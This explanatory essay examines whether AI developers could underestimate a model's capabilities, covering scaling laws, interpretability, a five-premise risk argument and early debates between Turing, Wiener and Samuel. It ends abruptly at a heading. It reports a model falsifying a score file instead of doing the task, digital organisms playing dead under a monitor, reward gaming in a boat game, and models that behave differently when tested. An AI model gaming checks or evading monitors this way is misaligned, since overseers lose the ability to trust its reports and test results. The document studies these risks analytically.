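# AI systems that outcompete people because their designers underestimated them

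## What developers know about the model they have trained

Companies that build large AI models do not fully know what those models can do. Some AI safety researchers worry about an extreme case in which a developer greatly underestimates a system's abilities and releases it on that basis, and the system gains resources, influence or control at people's expense before anyone corrects the estimate. The likelihood of such a mistake depends partly on how developers estimate a model's abilities, which in turn depends on how they make the model.

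Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means finding values for its weights.

### The stages of training

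Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The weights start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program calculates how to change each weight slightly to make the actual next token more likely, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next stretch of text.

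OpenAI reports that gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and was trained on trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), cites a projection that computing for pretraining alone will cost more than a billion dollars for some models by 2027.

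Pretraining produces a base model, which has a great deal of general knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further, a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of chosen examples and feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. In presenting GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

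After training, the weights stay fixed, but what people can get out of the model still varies with the prompt, the text that a user or a company gives it. It varies even more with the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The interim report of 2024 treats this work as a separate stage, "system integration", between fine-tuning and deployment, and adds a last stage of updates after deployment. With the same weights, a model that has a web browser, a place to run code and twenty tries can complete very different tasks from one that has to answer in one go.

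The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for each answer. A developer's estimate of a model's capabilities, if made at the end of pretraining, can therefore be out of date by release.

### Knowing the procedure without knowing the product

Developers write the training program. They choose the layout of the network, the training text, the quantity to minimise and the rule for adjusting the weights. The program then adjusts the weights without anyone choosing their individual values.

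Developers can explain the behaviour of ordinary software more precisely than that of a language model they have trained. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a video-game character who speaks a line of dialogue because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, no one can explain precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The grower supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

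In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík (2025) explains that each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Anyone can check one of these steps, but nobody can in practice work out from billions of them that the whole network will be able to solve a certain type of mathematical problem. Havlík, a philosopher, calls this "creation without understanding". He admits that the phrase exaggerates, since engineers set out to build such networks and know the principles on which they run.

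He also cites a 2021 experiment in which Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 and found that this could alter the outcome as much as choosing all the starting weights again at random. So even a complete description of the training procedure is a poor guide to the details of the network it will produce. Two networks that differ in detail may still perform alike on average, and developers have had the most success predicting average performance.

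In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out the argument that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the relevant mechanisms, whereas AI developers repeatedly modify random systems towards the behaviour they want. Systems that nobody understands are, on this argument, more likely to have unwanted effects, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The same page lists the objection that drug development also seems to proceed by trial and error, with little grasp of mechanism. The objection is fair, but it shows how much then depends on testing, since a drug company that cannot explain a compound knows only what its trials were able to show about it.

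### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

Pretraining does yield one very exact measurement. The cross-entropy loss, usually just "the loss", is the average error in predicting the next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came in position $i$. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{1.39}$, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had given each of four tokens a probability of 1/4. Lower is better for both numbers, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

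Developers measure the loss on text kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI tracks this loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on held-out data.

As developers spend more computation on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve:

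$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, and $L(C)$ is the loss at the end of training. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much computation a developer used. Text is partly unpredictable, so, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains, even a perfect language model could not bring the loss to zero. The other term, $aC^{-b}$, is the part that computation can remove. The constant $a$ sets its size, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as $C$ grows.

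The removable part of the loss can shrink slowly as computation grows. In an invented example, $E$ is 1.5, the removable part is 1.0 at today's budget, and $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the removable part by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.39. Ten thousand times the computation lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.13 and perplexity from about 12 to about 8.

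To use the formula, a developer trains a set of small models, finds the values of $E$, $a$ and $b$ that best fit their losses, and uses those values to predict the loss of a large model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with as much as 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4 and predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results from it.

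A common variant replaces computation with the two things that it pays for. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) uses the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{N_c}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_c}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data and the remaining letters are constants to fit. The paper also warns against extending a straight trend too far: as the loss approaches $E$, improvement slows and the curve flattens.

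Nobody knows how close current models are to the loss floor, $E$. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated the floor for recent text at 0.317 per byte (per-byte losses are much smaller than per-token losses). The best model it measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334, so if the estimate is right, only about 5 per cent of that model's loss would be removable. But the estimate comes from a fit to 28 settings, and a different floor would change the paper's other results.

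### What an average conceals

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, which is its error averaged over all the tokens in a text. Only a tiny share of those tokens depend on whether the model can multiply, or find a flaw in software. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that the probability of the correct answer rises from 1 per cent in a smaller model to 90 per cent in a larger one. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.5, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. Few people would notice that drop on a chart, even though only the larger model can multiply.

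*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) turns this idea into a theory. It supposes that a model learns separate skills one after another. Skill $k$ matters for a share $p_k$ of the predictions, and learning it cuts the loss on them from $b_k$ to $a_k$. If $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned none of the skills, the expected loss after the first $n$ is

$$L_n = L_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\,(b_k - a_k)$$

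With many skills, each somewhat rarer than the last, the total loss follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill all at once. Real networks may not learn in such discrete units. But if they do, a developer could at most infer from the loss how many skills a model has learned, not what the next one is for.

The loss also misses most of what happens after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for the industry in November 2026, but he lists this among its drawbacks. According to Mint's *Explained*, he says step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, though a change of tokenizer may have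 distorted the comparison.

Pachocki still thinks perplexity is worth watching, because models have tended to gain new abilities as it fell. He writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was "not at all clear a priori" which ability would appear at which value. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

### Extrapolation, tests and inspection

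A developer's beliefs about a model come from three sources. The first is extrapolating from earlier models, using a scaling law for the loss or a trend line through test scores. The second is testing the finished model by giving it tasks and recording how it does. The third is inspecting the network's internals, a field called interpretability.

Tests are the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that solves a problem it cannot have memorised has the ability to solve it, whereas a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, a different harness or more attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reliable testing before deployment has become harder. It also says that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that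 the models could meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

Developers could in principle fill the gap by inspecting the model, since they can see every weight. Amodei's essay describes the field's progress by the spring of 2025. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a combination of neurons that together represent a concept, such as hedging or hesitation. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them. They had also traced a few "circuits", chains of features that carry out a piece of reasoning. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The researchers had traced these circuits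 by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic aimed to be able to use interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

By July 2026 the company could read more of a model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. When applied to a running model, it produces a short list of words that often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

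In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which is good evidence that it uses the pattern in its reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that this set of patterns arose in training and that nobody at the company designed it. The set accounts for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity, but when the researchers suppressed it, Claude's multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, though it still spoke fluently.

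The lens was used in an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Another of Anthropic's examples is more relevant to estimating ability. While Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function, so inspection can reveal knowledge that a model's answer leaves out.

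Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens picks out only concepts that a single token can express, and that its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. They think it captures the underlying structure "only approximately and incompletely". Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, but the company has released code and a demonstration on openly available models, so others can check the method. The lens also can't produce a full list of what a model can do, because it reads the network's activity on a particular input, and someone first has to think of giving the model a protein sequence, for example.

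## The argument and its premises

A developer that can't list everything its model can do may still come to no harm. The abilities missing from the list could be trivial, or the developer could keep the model away from anything important. For people to lose out to a system that its makers underestimated, five things have to be true:

1. Developers do not know every ability of a model they have trained.
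2. Some of the unknown abilities may be large, and may matter in contests with people.
3. Developers set a system's access and autonomy by what they believe it can do.
4. The system, or those who use it, pursues ends that compete with people's.
5. People notice too late to restore their position.

A contest here is any process, such as a market, election, lawsuit or war, in which better performance brings money, influence or control. Access means what the system can reach, such as files, bank accounts or the internet. Autonomy means how much it can do before a person checks its work.

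### What each premise adds

Premise 1, that developers do not know every ability of their models, makes it possible for them to underestimate a system. A developer who did know every ability might still release a dangerous system out of recklessness or greed. The result could be just as bad, but underestimation would not be the cause, and better testing would not help.

Premise 2 is needed because underestimating a system's abilities matters here only if the system can outperform the people it competes with. A chatbot that turns out to be good at palindromes gains no such advantage. The comparison is with those people rather than with earlier models, since a model can improve enormously on its predecessor and still negotiate worse than a competent lawyer.

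Premise 3 links a developer's estimate of a model's abilities to the freedom the model is given. The premise would fail if a company treated every new model as dangerous until years of use had shown otherwise, because a low estimate would give the model no extra freedom. It also fails at careless companies that connect every model to everything regardless of test results, since they expose people to powerful systems without relying on an estimate.

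Without premise 4, people who underestimate a system just get more than they expected. A hospital that buys software to sort X-rays loses nothing if the software also spots early tumours. The premise can hold in two ways. The system may have acquired aims that its developers did not intend, though whether training works that way is contested. Or the people using it may want something at others' expense, which is true of almost any business with rivals. The second possibility is much easier to establish, but ordinary rivalry is also less alarming because societies have long experience of containing it.

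Premise 5 is that people notice the underestimate late and can't reverse the losses. The argument needs both parts, because people who notice early can correct the estimate, cut off the system's access and undo the damage, and some losses are reversible even after years. For example, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of strangers have copied.

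The argument needs all five premises, so the probability of the whole is a product:

$$P = P(1)\cdot P(2\mid 1)\cdot P(3\mid 1,2)\cdot P(4\mid 1,2,3)\cdot P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(2\mid 1)$ is the probability of premise 2 if premise 1 holds. With invented values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent, for one release of one system. If fifty releases each independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one such outcome would be $1 - 0.9919^{50}$, or about 33 per cent. Real releases aren't independent, because developers use similar tests and may share blind spots, and a near miss at one company would make the others more cautious. But someone can consistently think that the argument will probably fail for any given model and still worry about it over a decade.

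### A scenario

Suppose a company trains a model to help purchasing departments. Its testers run the model through a negotiation exercise once, without records of earlier deals, and it does about as well as a junior buyer. They never test it with a database of past contracts and the chance to rehearse each negotiation a thousand times. With those, it would outclass any human negotiator (premises 1 and 2).

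Because the test result was ordinary, the company lets customers connect the model to their accounts and sign contracts worth up to £50,000 without approval (premise 3). A trading firm adds the database and the rehearsals, and tells the model to gain control of the supply of a metal used in batteries (premise 4). Over six weeks the model signs 11,000 contracts with mines, shippers and warehouses. Each seller sees one modest deal. By the time battery makers discover that they can't buy the metal from anyone but the trading firm, the contracts already bind the sellers for ten years (premise 5).

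A test with the database would have revealed the skill, and a cap on total spending would have stopped the purchases in the first week. Even at the end, a court could cancel the contracts under competition law. This last remedy is a problem for premise 5, because people who are losing a contest can often change its rules. The scenario ends badly only if they are too slow, too divided or too dependent on the winner to change them.

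### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest objection denies premise 1. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people know how to order it to do. If that is right, anyone who knows the instructions given to a machine also knows what it can do.

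Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied to this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect of them. He thought the objection falsely assumed that a person who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Similarly, a programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

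Turing's reply shows that a programmer can know a machine's orders without knowing their results, but a surprise that comes from skipping a calculation is modest, since the programmer could still do the calculation. Later in the same paper, he made a stronger claim about machines that learn. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Developers of language models are in much the same position.

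### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against a popular form of the same objection, that machines can produce only what people have put into them, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He claimed that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective.

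His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). Programs of this kind choose a move by scoring the positions it could lead to:

$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures a feature of the position, such as the program's lead in pieces or the number of moves open to it (its mobility), and each $w$ is the weight given to that feature. For example, one move might win a piece but lose two units of mobility, while another wins no piece but gains four units of mobility. With a weight of 5 on pieces and 1 on mobility, the moves score 3 and 4, so the program chooses the second. If the weight on pieces rises to 10, the scores become 8 and 4, and the program chooses the first. A learning program adjusts the weights by finding the values that best fit the wins and losses in its past games. This changes its style of play, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working.

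Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a checkers program he wrote at IBM. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, without specifying how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that such programs "most definitely" escape the full control of their makers.

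The result is less striking than it sounds. According to the introductory book *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel was a below-average player. He consulted experts, but much of what they knew was a feel for the game or knowledge of particular opponents, which he found hard to turn into rules. Wiener himself noted that the programs played the endgame clumsily and kept using a strategy suited to a crowded board.

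The program also surpassed Samuel's skill without contradicting his expectations. He had set out to build something that could learn to beat him, and he could measure its progress by playing it. A designer can be worse than a machine at a task and still estimate its ability accurately. So the checkers program shows that a machine's skill can exceed its maker's, but it is weak evidence for premise 1. It could also do nothing except play checkers, so it had no access to the world.

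Wiener's other argument, about speed, supports premise 5. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but possibly not until long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to use it. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to maximise production and goes bankrupt because he doesn't see the mountain of unsold bottles until six months after he should have stopped.

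Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or believing that the human will is an illusion.

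Samuel's case is mainly about intentions, so it counts against the version of premise 4 in which the system has aims of its own, but it does little to weaken the rest of the argument. The bottle factory fits his description. The intention to make bottles was the owner's and nothing malfunctioned, but the owner was still ruined. Samuel also seems to concede more than he noticed, because a programmer who hasn't worked out what follows from an instruction won't know which subsidiary intentions to expect. His phrase about what goes in and comes out is true in the sense that the program and its inputs determine the result, but Turing had already explained why that doesn't let anyone foresee it.

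Samuel's account fits his own program better than it fits a language model, because he chose every feature on his list and could tell what each final weight meant. The developers of a language model choose neither the features nor the weights, and they can interpret only a fraction of what training produces.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later preoccupation with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. The same comments describe Wiener himself underestimating computers. In 1952 Wiener was complacent about them because he expected them always to be severely limited. He protested that machines which could turn speech into writing, or translate between languages, without human help were not in sight. Samuel reported that by 1981 the handling of information had gone well beyond what Wiener expected.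 But Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had also expected automatic factories sooner than they came, because he did not appreciate how hard it would be to give machines sight. Since he erred in both directions, his record is better evidence that people forecast machine abilities badly than that they always underestimate them.

Later in life, Wiener still worried that people misjudged machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that machines could get the upper hand and that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. He said some people had been so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they did not know what machines could and could not do. This is close to premise 3, since people who misunderstand what a machine can do will misjudge what to hand over to it.

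### Two statements from the era of large models

Wiener had to argue from a board game, but sixty years later researchers could point to abilities that had surprised the developers of general-purpose models. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) observed that the limits of early machine-learning models were often obvious. A model trained on pictures of handwritten digits could do little except sort such pictures. But recent large models often had capabilities that their designers did not at first realise.

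One example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its larger versions could do arithmetic, though nobody had trained them specifically for it. Another example is a model that matched images with text. After its release, users found that they could get much better synthesised pictures by adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request. Unreal Engine is a video-game graphics program.

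Both cases are good evidence for premise 1, although the developers found GPT-3's arithmetic ability in their own tests, while the public found the trick with the pictures. Neither is evidence for premise 2. A pocket calculator did arithmetic better than GPT-3, and the sharper pictures didn't make anyone lose an important contest. The dangerous abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss are ones that future models might have, such as giving instructions for building bombs if someone prompted them carefully.

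The paper also suggests that some abilities might evade detection. In one experiment, digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to detect when a monitor was watching and "played dead" until it had finished. People sometimes have reason to defeat a monitor too, as when Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions tests. Neither case involves a language model, and the paper calls covert behaviour in future models only conceivable. But if it happened, a model's failure on a test would be weaker evidence that it lacked an ability, and people would notice the ability later, which bears on premises 1 and 5. On premise 4, the paper adds that AI systems sometimes develop unintended goals, such as self-preservation or seeking power, as means to other ends.

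The paper called for large research groups to scan their models for many abilities that nobody had yet observed. It also proposed testing the detection method by planting a hidden ability in a model and seeing whether the method finds it.

Two years later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the worry a name, the "unexpected capabilities problem". Their subject was frontier models, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Such abilities, they argued, can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both in development and after release. They gave three reasons:

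- A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly.
- A general-purpose model could excel at so many tasks that nobody can test them all.
- People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by fine-tuning it, by giving it tools such as a search engine, or simply by asking it to reason step by step.

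The first reason is the most disputed, as the paper acknowledges. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, repeats the claim that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably, but notes that some researchers doubt whether emergent abilities are a fundamental property of larger models, and others find the concept poorly defined. Premise 1 could still be true if abilities never appeared suddenly. A developer can miss an ability that grew gradually if it never tests for it, and new tools can extend what a model can do without changing its weights.

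Anderljung and colleagues say more about premise 2 than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception. Any of these could decide a serious contest. In 2023, however, they did not think the models then in use had abilities this dangerous, so they were relying on expected progress to support premise 2.

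They also show how premise 3 can follow from good practice. They recommend that the results of a risk assessment determine whether and how a company deploys a model, and with what safeguards. The more closely a company follows this rule, the more its decisions about access depend on its estimate, and the more harm an underestimate will do. The paper's other recommendations partly offset this risk. Outside experts should examine the model, and developers should avoid large jumps in ability between generations and repeat the assessment if someone discovers a significant ability after release.

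A second assessment may come too late if the model has already spread. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. If someone had discovered a dangerous ability in the second week, Meta could have done little about the copies.

Most of the harm that *Frontier AI Regulation* describes comes from people who misuse a model, such as criminals and hostile governments, so the paper largely relies on the easier version of premise 4. Its case for regulation would hold even if no AI system ever had an aim of its own. It would also hold if people could always recover eventually, since an attack can do severe damage without leaving anyone at a permanent disadvantage. The paper therefore supports the first three premises more than it supports the conclusion that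 people lose out permanently.

### The argument from powerful black boxes

Grace and colleagues reach a broader conclusion from fewer premises. They set out the argument that powerful systems nobody understands may have catastrophic unwanted effects. Their argument has no premise about how capable people think a system is, or about competition between systems and people. A system that everyone knew to be powerful could cause such a catastrophe by accident.

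They also list two counterarguments. The first uses drug development to dispute the claim that people have usually understood the technology they build. Aspirin is a clear counterexample, since it had been on sale for about seventy years when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. This makes the claim doubtful, at least for technology as a whole.

The counterargument doesn't show that ignorance is safe. Ignorance of mechanism could be common and still make unwanted effects more likely. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, though nobody had properly tested its effects in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. Governments responded by demanding much stricter trials, and medicine has since used many poorly understood compounds with reasonable safety. The history of drugs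 therefore supports both sides, because lack of understanding is dangerous but systematic testing can make up for much of it.

How far testing can do for AI what it does for drugs depends on whether a model resembles a drug in the relevant ways. The drug sold in a pharmacy is the same compound that the trial tested, and customers can't improve it at home. It can't behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas Anderljung and colleagues point out that machine-learning models sometimes behave differently in testing and in use. And when a drug proves harmful, the regulator that withdraws it is as powerful as it was before, a condition that fails in the case Premise 5 describes. A model that stays on its developer's servers, with fixed tools and a gradual release, is much more like a drug than one whose weights anyone can download.

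The second counterargument is that the black-box argument shows only that AI is unusually risky for a technology, not that the risk is large. If an ordinary technology had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity, a technology a hundred times as risky would have a one-in-ten-million chance. Grace and colleagues rightly call this a gap in the argument, which concerns what may happen if the systems are powerful but doesn't show that they will be, or how an unwanted effect would grow into a catastrophe.

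The five premises fill part of that gap. They describe how ignorance could lead to harm when a system has a large ability, the access to use it and goals that conflict with people's, and people respond late. But the same counterargument applies to their conclusion, because people can lose a contest on any scale. In the scenario, the battery makers lose their supply of one metal. That would be a disaster for them and a nuisance for their customers, but it would hardly affect humanity as a whole. The argument supports an existential risk only if the system would win contests for control of the things everyone depends on, such as food, energy, weapons and government, before the losers could combine against it.

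## What counts as a capability surprise

The argument starts from an ability that developers don't know their model has. They may learn of it before release, after release or never, and the timing affects how much harm their ignorance can do. A capability surprise can be any of the following:

- An unforecast ability is one that the developers did not expect before training but find when they test the finished model.
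- An undetected ability is one that the model has at release but the developers' tests miss, so that someone finds it in use.
- An added ability is one that the model lacks at release and that someone creates later by using it in a new way, for example by connecting it to a new tool.

By these definitions, GPT-3's arithmetic counts as an unforecast capability, and the "Unreal Engine" trick for sharper pictures counts as an undetected one. Emergent abilities are hard to forecast from smaller models, but testing the larger model can still reveal them.

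It can be hard to tell an undetected ability from one added after release. A model has an ability if people can feasibly get it to do the task, so the distinction depends on what was feasible at release. Asking a model to reason step by step takes only a few words, so any ability this brings out was there from the start, even if nobody had thought to ask. Abilities that depend on a better harness are harder to classify, because a company with enough programmers might have built the harness before release. A workable rule is to call an ability undetected if the developer's testers could have brought it out with the methods and money they had.

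### Why the timing matters

Developers base release decisions largely on tests of the finished model. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a set of research priorities, notes that major deployment decisions rest on risk assessments. A wrong forecast of a model's capabilities therefore does little damage if a test of the finished model corrects it.

Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will find software flaws that take an expert an hour to find. Tests then show that it can find flaws that take an expert a week. The forecast was badly wrong, but the company can still restrict the model before anyone outside uses it. If the tests had also put the figure at an hour, the company would have released a much more capable model than it thought it had. Or the tests could be right at release, but a customer's new harness could raise the figure to a week six months later, so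 the company's decision would rest on an outdated estimate.

Only undetected and added abilities directly support the argument that people could lose out to a system its makers underestimated. An unforecast ability supports it only if something else goes wrong. Testers may not look for an ability that nobody expected, so it also goes undetected. Employees may give the model wide access inside the company before the tests are finished. Or the company may learn of the ability a week before launch, too late to build safeguards, and launch anyway for commercial reasons, though that would be recklessness rather than ignorance.

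### Abilities, strategies and tendencies

A system can also surprise people without having an ability they did not know about. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and the match. The move was a surprising strategy rather than a surprising capability, because DeepMind already knew AlphaGo could play Go extremely well. It had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous October.

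Later that year, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored more than human players typically did. Nobody had expected the program to score points that way, although steering a boat in a circle was not a new ability.

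Surprising strategies still matter to the argument, because people prepare defences against the strategies they know. A company could correctly measure how well a model trades shares and still fail to foresee the trades it uses to corner a market. Better measurement of the model's trading skill would not have prevented that surprise, though it would help when the company has missed an ability altogether.

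A tendency is what a system is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do. Song and colleagues name both capability and propensity (another word for tendency) in their section on dangerous systems. Nobody could have been surprised that Claude Opus 4.6 was able to edit files, but it was surprising that it cheated by falsifying a score file. Surprising tendencies bear on premise 4, which is about whether a system pursues ends that compete with people's. A developer can be wrong about these tendencies even if it has measured every ability correctly.

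### Who is surprised

It also matters whose expectations were wrong. The developer's beliefs usually determine the terms of release, so its ignorance matters most to premise 3, that access and autonomy depend on what developers believe a system can do. Customers make similar decisions when they connect a model to their bank accounts or let it sign contracts, and may know much less about it than the developer.

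Outside experts, regulators and the public matter more to premise 5, that people notice too late, because they may have to respond if something goes wrong. If a developer keeps an ability secret, the developer isn't surprised by it, but everyone else may still react late. The public is also sometimes amazed by an ability the developer measured long before.

### Google's model and Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google program had taught itself a language it had never seen. According to BuzzFeed News, correspondent Scott Pelley said the program "adapted on its own" when someone questioned it in Bengali. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that after very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". CBS, which broadcasts *60 Minutes*, told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, the language model behind Google's new chatbot,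 Bard, though many people took it to be Bard itself.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM had trained on Bengali. Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the training data, according to Google's paper on the model. Even that small a share of a trillion tokens would be 260 million tokens. Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesman said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions.

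This narrower claim is more plausible, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further when he demonstrated PaLM in 2022. He said it had never seen parallel sentences, meaning the same sentence in both Bengali and English. But PaLM's training data did include such examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), a later analysis of that data, counts 43,046 parallel texts for Bengali. French had about 150 times as many, so PaLM may well have translated Bengali better than so few examples would suggest.

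Mitchell's reply refutes the claim that PaLM had never seen the language. It doesn't settle whether Google was surprised, because a developer can fail to foresee an ability even when its source is in the training data. AIwire (2023) reported that Mitchell accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of what the data contained. A company that could easily have checked its data may still not know what is in it, and may make decisions based on that ignorance.

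The Bengali case was at most an ability nobody had forecast. Pichai had shown it on stage about a year before the broadcast, so Google knew of it before Bard existed, and only the viewers were surprised in 2023. The extent of the ability was also unclear. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. Without an answer, nobody could say how far the model had exceeded expectations.

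### Chess from a text-completion model

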